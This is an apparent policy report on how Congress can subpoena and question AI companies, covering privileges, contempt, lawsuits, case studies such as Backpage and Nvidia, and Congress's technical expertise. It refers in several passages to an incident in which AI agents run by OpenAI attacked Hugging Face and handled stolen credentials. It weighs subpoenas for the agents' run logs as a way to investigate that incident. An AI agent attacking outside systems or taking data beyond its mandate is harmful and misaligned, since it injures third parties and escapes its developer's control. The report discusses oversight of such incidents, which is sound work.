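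The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to incriminate themselves before Congress, so Sam Altman could decline to answer a question on that ground. Corporations have no such right, so OpenAI could not use it to withhold its emails. An employee also could not withhold the company's files to avoid incriminating himself, under the rule the Supreme Court applied to a federal grand jury subpoena in *Braswell v. United States* (1988).

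Free speech objections to subpoenas have fared better in Congress than in court. The Supreme Court has never relied on the First Amendment to strike down a congressional subpoena. But in 1971 a House subcommittee demanded unused footage from a CBS documentary, *The Selling of the Pentagon*, and the network's president, Frank Stanton, refused. The subcommittee voted unanimously to hold him in contempt and the full committee agreed, 25 to 13, but the House sent the matter back to the committee after several members warned of a chilling effect on the press. An AI company might win similar sympathy if a committee demanded its internal debates about which political opinions a chatbot may express, though it would have more trouble claiming that a security log is speech.

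Logs can also contain customers' conversations, code or passwords. Judges may respond to privacy concerns by narrowing a demand without blocking it. When a federal appeals court upheld the subpoenas to Trump's banks, it told the trial judge to consider withholding some sensitive details, such as records of employees' medical care. (The Supreme Court later threw out that ruling for other reasons.) The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also restricts when some online services may disclose the contents of users' messages, and it contains no explicit exception for Congress. It is unclear whether a chatbot company could rely on the act against a committee. In a safety investigation, the committee can avoid most of these problems by letting the company remove customers' names and messages.

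National security objections are mainly for the government to raise. A company can't claim executive privilege, which belongs to the executive branch. But the government can sue to keep a company from complying, as it did in the 1970s to stop AT&T from giving a House subcommittee records of national security wiretaps. The D.C. Circuit told the two branches to look for a compromise. The Trump administration could try the same with records of an AI company's work for the military or the intelligence agencies. If the records are classified, committee staff would need security clearances to read them.

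A company can also object that a demand is too broad. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonably broad or burdensome subpoenas, but in *McPhaul v. United States* (1960) the Supreme Court allowed a congressional subcommittee's demand for "all records, correspondence, and memoranda" of an organization. The Court said the subcommittee was investigating a broad subject and couldn't be expected to know which files existed.

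### What happens to the documents afterwards

Once a company hands over a document, it mostly loses control of it. In the House, a committee that receives confidential material in a closed session can normally release it by majority vote. From January, Democrats could therefore publish OpenAI's files over the objections of OpenAI and every Republican on the committee. The Speech or Debate Clause would make it very hard for the company to sue the committee. The Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that the clause does not cover a member's own efforts to inform the public, so the company might have a claim against a member who acted alone in giving a secret to the press, but only after the secret was public.

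The company has much more leverage before it hands anything over. In *Yellin v. United States* (1963), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a witness who had refused to answer questions in public, because the committee had ignored its own rule on when to question people privately. If a committee's rules promise confidential treatment, the company should therefore insist on it before handing over the file.

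Committees have agreed to unusual restrictions to get documents. In a Reagan-era dispute described by the Supreme Court, the administration let members of Congress see contested Interior Department documents for one day, with no photocopying, little note-taking and no staff. In the 1990s the Clinton White House gave a Senate committee a lawyer's notes after the Senate conceded that the president had not waived any privilege. Companies can ask for similar terms. A committee can also accept a narrower set of documents, written answers or a different witness.

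A one-day viewing without staff would be useless for agent logs, though. The outside researchers had six days and still needed AI to get through the transcripts. A better arrangement would give a few technically trained staff several weeks with searchable logs on a computer that isn't connected to the internet. The committee could agree to give OpenAI a chance to object before copying anything. OpenAI would be relying on the committee's word, since courts are reluctant to police how Congress runs its own affairs.

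### Logs, risk assessments and weights

Suppose House Oversight subpoenas OpenAI in January for three things: the run logs of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the company's internal risk assessments of the main model involved, and that model's weights. The committee's authority is clear, and it can cite the FRONTIER Act's proposals for audits and incident reports to show a legislative purpose. The demands differ in pertinence and in the objections OpenAI could raise.

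The logs are an easy case because they record what the agents did, which bears directly on what companies should have to monitor and report. There are far too many to read, so the committee would do better to name particular tests and dates than to ask for everything. The request should include May and June, which the outside review mostly left out. OpenAI can fairly ask to remove stolen credentials and other people's data, and to keep the attack methods out of public view. These are reasons to handle the logs carefully, but I don't think any of them justifies withholding the logs altogether.

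The risk assessments are at least as relevant, because they would show what OpenAI thought the model could do and which safeguards it considered necessary. OpenAI would probably resist by claiming privilege. Copying a lawyer on an email doesn't turn an engineer's assessment into legal advice, but OpenAI would have a much stronger claim over a report that its lawyers commissioned after the attack to prepare for lawsuits. The committee could ask for a list of every document that OpenAI withholds as privileged, with its date, author and recipients, and begin with the assessments from before July.

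Model weights are the hard case, and no court has considered a similar one. One question is whether a subpoena covers them at all. House rules let committees demand books, records, correspondence, memoranda, papers and documents. A file of numbers is arguably a record, but the House wasn't thinking of records that work as machines when it wrote the rule. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's rule is a safer basis for demanding weights because it adds "any other materials."

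OpenAI could also question whether the weights are pertinent, since staff can't learn what a model does by reading them. They would have to run the model, which takes specialized chips and engineers that a committee doesn't have. Anyone who stole the committee's copy would have one of OpenAI's most capable models without the safeguards that OpenAI puts around its products. OpenAI could argue that the demand is unreasonably burdensome, because Congress would learn more, at far less risk, from supervised tests on OpenAI's computers. I suspect a judge would be sympathetic, although only the test for presidents' papers explicitly requires courts to consider other sources.

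A subpoena can compel testimony and the production of existing material, but the rules don't clearly let a committee order a company to run new experiments, such as supervised tests. The committee would probably have to negotiate for those, perhaps by offering to drop its demand for the model's weights.

### The demand to sixteen companies

On 13 March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to sixteen technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. He asked for all their documents and communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence*. The request covered about five years.

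The House Judiciary Committee's sixteen demands of 13 March were almost certainly voluntary requests that the companies were legally free to ignore, although Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* and Tina Nguyen of The Verge called them subpoenas. The *Letters* page on the committee's website labels eight demands from 26 February and one from 6 March as subpoenas, but lists all sixteen from 13 March as letters or requests "for information." Bloomberg's Billy House (2025) also described them as letters in *Key House Republican Pushes Apple, Microsoft in Online Censorship Fight*.

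Subpoenas with the same wording would probably have been valid. Jordan said he wanted to know whether officials had coerced or colluded with AI companies to censor speech, to inform legislation protecting civil liberties. Congress can legislate on what officials may ask of private companies, and courts defer to Congress most when it investigates the government. "All documents and communications" over five years is a lot to search for, but the demand covered only one subject and one administration's contacts, so it was narrower than the one the Supreme Court allowed in *McPhaul*.

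Critics saw this as a partisan exercise. Nguyen described it as part of Jordan's "long-running quest" to prove that the tech industry is out to silence conservatives. The House Judiciary Committee had already subpoenaed large technology companies on the same theme in February 2023, according to its *Chairman Jordan Demands Documents of Renewed Big Tech and FBI Outreach* (2024). The 2025 letters asked about pressure from Biden's officials but not Trump's, and they left out xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, was then working for the Trump administration.

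The criticism is persuasive, but it would not have helped a company in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Investigation of the Trump Indictment* explains, in discussing another politically charged House inquiry, that judges have asked whether Congress could legislate on a subject, not why members chose to investigate it. Whether the government pressures AI companies to shape their models' answers is a legitimate question, even when a partisan chair asks it. The inquiry would have been better if it had covered both administrations.

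In November 2025, Jordan subpoenaed OpenAI for its communications with foreign governments about content moderation, according to MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reported his concern that rules in places such as the European Union, the UK and Brazil would limit what Americans can say on AI platforms.

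In March 2026, House Judiciary Committee Chairman Jim Jordan reminded OpenAI, xAI and eight other companies that his subpoenas were "continuing in nature," so they had to preserve and hand over new messages, including those set to delete automatically. By then the companies had produced thousands of internal documents and communications, according to the committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). The committee also said the subpoenas let companies share documents without interference from foreign governments.

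House subpoenas lapse with the Congress that issued them. Jordan's will expire on 3 January unless the committee's next chair renews them.

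## What can Congress do when a company refuses?

A company that defies a valid subpoena is breaking the law, but a committee can't punish it or seize its files. The full House or Senate has to act first, and then it usually needs a prosecutor or a judge. Against an AI company, the best option is probably a Senate lawsuit, though the Senate's suit against the website Backpage took about a year to produce documents. The House is in a weaker position. Both chambers often get more by threatening a subpoena than by enforcing one.

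| Route | Who votes | Who decides | Penalty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal contempt | The committee, then the full House or Senate | Federal prosecutors, a grand jury and a trial court | For a person, one to twelve months in jail and a fine of up to $100,000 | Under a year to a conviction in a fast case, then possibly years of appeals |
| Lawsuit | Usually the committee, then the full chamber | A federal judge | Fines or jail until the witness obeys the court's order | About a year for Backpage, often longer for government officials |
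| Detention by Congress | The full House or Senate | The same chamber, though a court can review the detention | Detention until the witness complies or, in the House, until the session ends | Unknown, since neither chamber has done it since 1935 |

### Criminal contempt

An 1857 statute, now 2 U.S.C. 192 and 194, makes it a misdemeanor to willfully refuse to testify or hand over documents under a congressional subpoena. Garvey (2017) describes the process in *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*. The committee votes to report the refusal to its chamber, after a subcommittee vote if a subcommittee issued the subpoena. If the full House or Senate then approves a resolution, its presiding officer certifies the case to the U.S. attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for the district. The prosecutor is supposed to take the case to a grand jury, which decides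 whether to indict.

This procedure punishes the witness but doesn't necessarily get the committee its documents. A witness who complies after the chamber has voted can still be convicted, so witnesses have little reason to cooperate after the vote. In a few cases, though, the House has told prosecutors that it no longer wanted to proceed because the witness had complied.

The penalties are also small for a large company. A company can't go to jail, and its maximum fine for a misdemeanor like this one is normally $200,000. A committee therefore has more leverage if it also subpoenas a named executive, who could go to jail.

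Even a fast prosecution can come too late to help the committee. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, defied a subpoena from the House committee investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The House voted to hold him in contempt on 21 October 2021, a grand jury indicted him three weeks later, and a jury convicted him in July 2022. His appeals kept him out of prison until July 2024. The committee had ended 18 months earlier without getting his testimony.

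### Why the Justice Department matters

The statute gives the U.S. attorney a "duty" to bring the case before a grand jury. Courts have disagreed about whether the prosecutor may decline, and the Justice Department has long maintained that the prosecutor may. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Subpoenas* (2019), the House held current or former executive branch officials in criminal contempt four times between 2008 and 2014, and the department didn't take any of the cases to a grand jury.

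Those officials claimed constitutional privileges that a company doesn't have, so prosecutors would find it harder to justify dropping a case against OpenAI. But Congress has no reliable way to make them prosecute.

The Justice Department has changed its approach to the statutes, though the statutes themselves don't appear to have changed in 2025 or 2026. In 2025 it stopped defending the conviction of Peter Navarro, another Trump adviser who had defied the January 6 committee. In February 2026 it asked to dismiss the case against Bannon, who had already served his sentence.

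If the next House held Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in contempt, the president's administration would decide whether to prosecute him. Lau and colleagues report that the president personally lobbied Nvidia's board to give Huang his job back. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The department could still prosecute him for contempt, but Huang would have less to fear than most witnesses.

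Witnesses whom the administration dislikes have more reason to fear prosecution. In January 2026 the House Oversight Committee voted to recommend contempt charges against Bill and Hillary Clinton, who had refused to appear for depositions about Jeffrey Epstein. They had good reason to think that Trump's Justice Department would prosecute them, and before the full House could vote, they agreed to testify.

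The Congress that opens in January 2027 will end about two weeks before Trump's term does, so his appointees will receive every contempt case it sends. But prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so an executive who defies a subpoena in 2027 could still be prosecuted under the next president, unless Trump pardons them first.

### Suing the company

Under a 1978 statute, now 28 U.S.C. 1365, the Senate can ask the federal district court in Washington to enforce a subpoena without the Justice Department's cooperation. The committee reports the refusal, the full Senate votes to sue, and the Senate's own lawyers file the case. If the judge finds the subpoena valid, the court orders the witness to comply. A witness who still refuses is in contempt of court and can go to jail until they comply.

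The judge can fine a company an amount that grows every day until it hands over the documents, so the company always has a reason to comply. This is a much more serious threat to OpenAI than a single fine of $200,000.

The main obstacle is the Senate vote. The resolution may need 60 votes in practice because opponents can filibuster it. Democrats will have at least 56 seats, so they might need four Republicans to sue an AI company. The statute generally doesn't cover executive branch officials who refuse in their official capacity, but that exception wouldn't help a private company.

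The House has no equivalent statute, but it has authorized committees to sue. In *Committee on the Judiciary v. Miers* (2008), a federal judge held that the Constitution implicitly allowed a House committee to sue to enforce a subpoena to a former White House counsel. A panel of the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in another case in 2020, but the court later vacated that ruling. OpenAI could therefore spend months arguing that a House committee has no right to sue it, before a judge considered the subpoena itself.

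A House committee that expects a company to refuse may do better to ask a Senate committee to issue the subpoena.

### The Senate against Backpage

Backpage was a classified advertising website that carried many ads for commercial sex. In July 2015, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed the company to find out how it screened those ads for sex trafficking, including of children. After Backpage objected, the subcommittee withdrew that subpoena and on 1 October sent a narrower one to Carl Ferrer, the chief executive. He withheld most of the material it required and failed to appear at a hearing in November.

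The full committee voted unanimously in February 2016 to recommend a lawsuit. On 17 March the Senate approved it by 96 votes to 0. The Senate directed its lawyers to sue and didn't ask for a criminal prosecution, although people often describe this as a contempt vote.

The lawyers filed the case at the end of March and asked the court to enforce only three of the subpoena's eight document requests, those that dealt most directly with how Backpage reviewed its ads. Ferrer argued that the First Amendment protected the company's editorial decisions. On 5 August Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled against him and ordered him to produce the documents. He asked higher courts to put the order on hold while he appealed, and the Supreme Court refused on 13 September.

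Backpage delivered most of its documents that autumn and eventually produced more than a million pages. In January 2017 the subcommittee reported that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that a child was for sale and then published the edited ads, a practice the company was unlikely to disclose voluntarily.

The Senate voted five and a half months after the second subpoena and got a court order after ten months. The report appeared after fifteen months, or eighteen months after the first subpoena. It took this long even though the Senate was unanimous and almost nobody wanted to defend the company. OpenAI would have more allies, and by the time a committee obtained records about one of its models, it would probably have moved on to another.

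The victory also set little precedent. In May 2017 the D.C. Circuit dismissed Ferrer's appeal as moot because the subcommittee had finished its investigation, and it vacated Collyer's orders. Other judges can still find her reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### When a Congress ends

Each House lasts two years. If Robert Garcia subpoenaed OpenAI for the House Oversight Committee in March 2027 and the case moved as quickly as Backpage's, he would have a court order in January 2028 and most of the documents that spring. The House's term ends on 3 January 2029, which leaves time to write a report, but a slow appeal or a long dispute over the House's right to sue could use up that time.

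House subpoenas expire at the end of each Congress, so the next chair has to reissue them, and the new House has to decide whether to continue any lawsuit. The Oversight Committee subpoenaed Mazars, Trump's accounting firm, in 2019 and had to reissue the subpoena in February 2021, after a new Congress had opened. Trump settled in September 2022, and documents began to arrive. Republicans won the House two months later, and in 2023 the committee's new chair dropped the matter.

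Only a third of senators face election at a time, so the Senate considers itself a continuing body and treats its subpoenas and lawsuits as carrying over from one Congress to the next. A new committee chair can abandon them, however. A criminal prosecution also continues after the Congress that requested it ends, as Bannon's did.

### Detention by Congress

Congress can also detain a witness on its own authority, a power known as inherent contempt. The full House or Senate orders its sergeant-at-arms to arrest the person and bring them before the chamber. Members present the charges, hear the person's defense, and vote. The chamber can hold the person in the Capitol or perhaps in a local jail.

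The House and Senate began 14 such proceedings between 1795 and 1857, and Garvey counts eight as successful because the witness cooperated or was punished. The Supreme Court has upheld the power several times. In *Jurney v. MacCracken* (1935), it let the Senate punish a lawyer after papers subpoenaed by a committee were destroyed, even though it was too late to recover them. Neither chamber has used the power since.

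A chamber can detain someone without prosecutors or a judge, but the person can immediately ask a court for release. A trial before the whole chamber would also take time from other business, although a committee could hear the evidence and leave only the final vote to the full chamber. The House can't detain anyone beyond the end of its session, so a witness it arrests in December may have to wait only a few weeks for release.

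It seems very unlikely that either chamber will arrest an AI executive. Some lawyers have proposed fines instead, which would make more sense for a company. Garvey finds an argument for fines in old Supreme Court opinions but no example of Congress imposing one. In July 2024 the House voted 210 to 204 against a resolution to fine Attorney General Merrick Garland $10,000 a day for withholding a recording.

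### How a threat brought Nvidia to Congress

Congress's investigation of Nvidia is the best recent example of what a credible subpoena threat can achieve, although it doesn't concern how companies train or test frontier models. Nvidia mainly supplies the chips that AI companies use, and Congress is investigating whether restricted chips reached China and whether Chinese intelligence had access to the company's chief executive.

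In late October 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Jensen Huang had a close relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that bought Nvidia's chips. U.S. intelligence officials had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset, and Megaspeed already faced accusations of helping restricted chips reach China. Nvidia and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing.

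On 10 November Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he was prepared to subpoena Huang if Huang didn't respond by the next day to a request for a closed-door briefing, according to ABC News' *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Mast and the chairs of the Intelligence Committee and the select committee on China then wrote to Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, asking for transcribed interviews on 1 and 2 December. They gave both men until 8 p.m. on 13 November to accept in writing, "or a subpoena will be issued" (IANS, 2026). The chairmen described the December date as an accommodation to Huang, who had just resigned.

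Both interviews took place on schedule, and there is no public sign that the chairmen had to issue a subpoena. Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang by then. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* that Republican leaders dropped the Intelligence Committee from the interviews, although its senior Democrat, Jim Himes, wanted to attend.

Huang testified under oath, which is unusual for a transcribed interview. The House Foreign Affairs Committee counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). By the committee's account, Huang couldn't say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped. But Dan Traficonte, an expert on U.S.-China technology competition, told CBS News in *After evasive House hearing,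 here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* that Huang seemed to be choosing his words carefully and did not strike him as disingenuous.

Teter answered questions for about nine hours the next day. Members of both parties said he contradicted Huang. For example, Huang had named Teter as the person responsible for complying with export rules, but Teter described a group of about 52 people, according to Gregory Meeks, the Foreign Affairs Committee's senior Democrat. Paoletto (2026), in *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*, quotes Meeks as concluding that "there was no one really in charge." Most public information about Teter's interview comes from the members who questioned him and from Nvidia, which said he had explained its compliance program. The chairmen released Huang's transcript on 4 December, so readers can at least check claims about what Huang said.

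On 3 December Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. He told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though in May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He still maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules, and said he didn't recall when he had learned that the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

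The committee has used the same approach with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department approves chip exports. It authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Nvidia had reasons to talk to Congress besides the subpoena threat. It had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value after Huang resigned, it needs the government's permission to sell its best chips abroad, and members of both parties were trying to add export restrictions to the annual defense bill.

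Still, OpenAI was also in trouble when members wrote to it about the Hugging Face attack, and its answers were late or incomplete. The chairmen who sent the Nvidia letters could follow through, and they gave two named people one date each and a deadline of about a day. Committees could easily do the same with the staff who ran OpenAI's tests.

### Lying to Congress and destroying evidence

A company can lawfully ignore a voluntary letter, but it can't lawfully lie to a committee's investigators. Three crimes matter most here, and none of them requires a subpoena:

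- False statements (18 U.S.C. 1001), which carry up to five years in prison even without an oath, include written answers as well as spoken ones.
- Perjury (18 U.S.C. 1621) carries the same maximum and requires an oath.
- Obstruction (18 U.S.C. 1505) means corruptly interfering with a congressional inquiry, for instance by hiding or altering documents, and can also bring five years.

Destroying a record to keep it out of a congressional proceeding can bring up to 20 years in prison under a separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 1512. All of these penalties are far heavier than the maximum of one year in jail for defying a subpoena outright.

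People have gone to prison for such crimes. Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying in a written statement to two congressional committees about a planned Trump tower in Moscow. Roger Stone, a Trump associate, spoke voluntarily to the House Intelligence Committee in 2017, and a jury convicted him in 2019 of lying to it, obstructing its inquiry and tampering with a witness. Trump commuted Stone's sentence and then pardoned him. As with contempt, an administration can choose not to punish these crimes.

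The false statements law may not cover OpenAI's reply to Representative Casar, who wrote without a committee's authority. It is much more likely to cover a reply to Senator Hawley, who wrote as a subcommittee chair.

A witness who falsely says "I do not recall" is hard to prosecute because the government would have to prove that the witness did remember, usually with something like a recent email or message on the subject. WXXI News reported that Huang told the House committees he had been regularly deleting his messages, including those with Trump, and promised to keep them from then on. Deleting messages can be obstruction if it is done to keep them from a committee rather than out of habit.

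AI companies may delete agent logs automatically because there are so many. As soon as a committee learns of an incident, it should therefore ask the company to preserve its records, without waiting to decide whether to subpoena them. The request may not be binding, but the company would have a much harder time passing off a later deletion as routine.

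## Does Congress have the expertise to question AI developers?

Congress has enough expertise to ask AI developers good questions, but not enough to check many of the answers. Most members can follow an executive's account of who decided what. Their staff can write technically informed letters, such as Representative Casar's 23 questions to OpenAI, but probably few staffers could analyze an agent's logs. Congress has no office set up to test a developer's claims about a model.

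A few members of Congress know AI well. Representative Jay Obernolte has a master's degree in AI, Ted Lieu studied computer science, and Bill Foster was a particle physicist. Most members have no such training, and the questions they ask in public are the best evidence of how they manage without it.

### Mark Zuckerberg in 2018

On 10 April 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified at a joint hearing of the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees. Senators wanted to know how Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The best-known question came from Orrin Hatch, an 84-year-old Republican from Utah, who asked how Facebook could sustain its business if users didn't pay. "Senator, we run ads," Zuckerberg replied.

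This exchange is weak evidence that senators don't understand technology, though people often cite it as proof. In the same turn, Hatch remarked that websites that don't charge for access get value from their users in some other way, so he evidently knew the answer. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, did get a detail wrong when he asked about "emailing" within WhatsApp, a messaging app. But his underlying question, whether the content of private messages influenced the ads people saw, was reasonable.

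The format was a bigger problem, because forty-four senators had five minutes each and the questioning started over on a new subject dozens of times. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, asked whether Facebook could track people's browsing after they logged off, and Zuckerberg said his team should follow up. Senator Blumenthal showed him the terms of the app that had collected the data. The terms allowed the app's developer to sell the data, and Zuckerberg said he had never seen them.

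About four hours in, Kamala Harris, then a California senator, listed important questions that Zuckerberg had failed to answer, including Wicker's. She then asked whether Facebook's leaders had discussed telling users about the data when they learned of the problem in 2015. He said he didn't remember such a conversation, and her time ran out soon after. Facebook sent the senators hundreds of pages of written answers two months later, when far fewer people were paying attention.

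### Sam Altman in 2023

Sam Altman first testified before Congress on 16 May 2023, to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier written statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman answered the question about jobs.

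Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, testified alongside Altman. He pointed out that Altman still hadn't told the senators what his worst fear was, and Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman then said that the technology could "cause significant harm to the world," a line that ITPro Today's *Tech Titans Including Musk, Zuckerberg Gather on Capitol Hill To Talk AI* later quoted. A committee can easily repeat this by seating an independent expert next to the executive and asking the expert what the executive left out.

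Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked how OpenAI decided that a model was safe enough to release. Altman said the company had spent more than six months on safety work after training GPT-4, including deciding what its standards should be. Coons then redirected him to another part of the question, about building values into models, and Altman didn't explain what the standards were. Asking a follow-up such as "Which test result would have delayed the release?" requires no engineering knowledge, but the senator has to notice that the answer is incomplete.

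Altman also told Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that he had no equity in OpenAI. Kennedy joked that Altman needed a lawyer or an agent, and didn't ask about indirect interests. Altman later said that he had a small stake through an old investment fund. A lawyer on the committee's staff might have suggested asking whether he held equity "directly or indirectly" in the company.

### The House roundtable of April 2026

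On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee invited AI executives, academics and companies that use AI to a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power." The members' questions ranged widely, according to AP. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about fake pornographic images of real people. Others raised energy use, the war with Iran, and whether a model might refuse on moral grounds to support a military strike.

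Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Crane's question was fair, but it invited opinions that nobody in the room could check. Many members also mentioned Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected customers because it considered the model's hacking abilities so strong. AP's report mentions no question about how Anthropic tested those abilities.

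Casar's letter four months later was much more specific. He and his colleagues were asking about a particular incident and didn't have to share time with anyone.

### Longer turns

By default, each member of a House committee gets five minutes to question a witness, but the rules let the committee set aside up to an hour for longer questioning, divided equally between the parties. The committee can give this time to a few members or to its staff. The House Judiciary Committee used this rule in September 2019 to question Corey Lewandowski, President Trump's former campaign manager. After Lewandowski had frustrated members for hours, Barry Berke, a lawyer for the committee, questioned him for half an hour. Berke confronted him with his own television interviews and got him to say that he had no obligation to be honest with the media.

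Longer questioning doesn't guarantee answers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang often said he didn't recall, even in a day-long interview. But his interviewers could check his account against his general counsel's the next day, which is hard to do in five minutes of questioning.

### Committee staff

Members rely on their staff to prepare questions for AI developers, and committees have fewer staff than they once did. House standing committees employed more than 2,000 people in the early 1990s. Republicans cut that number to roughly 1,300 after taking over the House in 1995, and it has never returned to its earlier level.

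In 2017 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit, surveyed senior congressional staff. In that survey, 83% said it was very important that staff have the knowledge and skills to support members' work, but only 15% were very satisfied that staff had them. The survey covered every subject, not just technology, and it predates the current AI industry.

Committee staff are good at some of the work. The Senate staff who investigated Backpage mainly looked for emails and policies that any careful lawyer could understand. An inquiry into the Hugging Face attack would need lawyers to read OpenAI's emails, but it would also need people who could search agent transcripts and recognize an incomplete log. Three specialists, with help from AI, couldn't finish that work in six days.

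By custom, the majority controls about two thirds of a House committee's staff budget. Democrats will therefore have many positions to fill in January and could hire engineers for some of them.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress used to have its own agency for studying technology. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to identify the likely benefits and harms of new technologies early, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Committee chairs could request studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set the office's policies. Over more than two decades, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. It laid out options for Congress without recommending one.

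The Office of Technology Assessment could test a claim by examining the evidence for it. In 1983, for example, it reviewed the research on lie detectors and found that the studies didn't show the tests were valid for screening employees. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from using them for screening.

The office was small. Its annual budget peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 dollars. For its last decade, the law capped its staff at 143, though it relied heavily on contractors.

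Critics in Congress said that the Office of Technology Assessment was slow and expensive, that some of its reports were biased, and above all that it duplicated other agencies' work. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 on a promise of smaller government, and the office was easy to cut. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written before Congress had decided whether to keep the office, quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee as arguing that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995.

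The complaint about speed would be even more serious today, because an assessment often took more than a year and a frontier developer may release several models in that time.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for this, but the final spending law left it out. The 1972 law lets the board subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, which would help in an AI inquiry. But it also prohibits the office from operating laboratories or test facilities, so the office might have to hire outside researchers to evaluate a model, or ask Congress to amend the law.

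### What replaced it

Congress gave much of the work of assessing technology to its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team and announced plans to expand the team from 49 to 140 analysts. The team gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in one year, according to testimony by Gene Dodaro (2025), then the head of GAO.

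GAO has studied generative AI, but although it has broad rights to federal agencies' records, it usually can't demand records from a private company that isn't spending federal money. A 2025 assessment illustrates this limit. It found that companies generally weren't reporting details of how much energy and water their AI systems used. GAO could explain to a committee how OpenAI's agents are supposed to work, but it would need the committee's subpoena or OpenAI's cooperation to find out what they did.

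GAO is also shrinking. In her testimony, *Fiscal Year 2027*, acting head Orice Williams Brown (2026) reports the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025 and 3,353 in 2026. She asked for enough money to employ 3,210 in 2027, about a tenth fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024. She doesn't say how many of them work on science and technology, and she names upcoming technology assessments on hydrogen energy, water sensors and critical minerals only as examples.

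House Republicans proposed a much deeper cut in 2025, of nearly half of GAO's funding. Dodaro warned that it would eliminate at least 2,200 jobs, or 63% of the workforce, and reverse the effort to build scientific expertise inside Congress, MeriTalk reported. The proposal failed, according to ArcaMax.

The Congressional Research Service has roughly 600 employees, down from more than 800 in the mid-1980s, and they cover every subject Congress deals with. Its analysts can explain a technical term or the law on subpoenas, write a confidential memo and suggest witnesses, but they don't investigate companies.

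Fellowship programs place scientists and engineers in congressional offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and its partner societies send about 30 a year, and TechCongress, a nonprofit, has placed technologists since 2016. When a company briefs staff, a fellow can point out an answer that makes no sense. But most fellows leave after about a year, and outside organizations pay them. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about the dangers of AI, was funding fellows in offices that worked on AI policy, which critics saw as a way to buy influence.

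| Source of expertise | Size | Most useful for | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment (closed in 1995) | Up to 143 staff, plus contractors | Independent study of a technical claim | Slow, and not allowed to run test facilities |
| GAO's science and technology team | 49 analysts in 2019, with plans for 140 | Technology assessments and quick consultations | Few rights to private companies' records |
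| Congressional Research Service | Roughly 600 staff for all subjects | Explaining the law and the technology | Doesn't investigate companies |
| Fellows | A few dozen a year | Helping staff to prepare questions and read documents | Short stays, paid for by outsiders |

### What researchers told members in September 2026

Members can also ask researchers directly. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, invited lawmakers to a private, one-hour briefing on 16 September. Stan (2026) reported beforehand, in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, that the speakers would be Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who had examined the Hugging Face attack.

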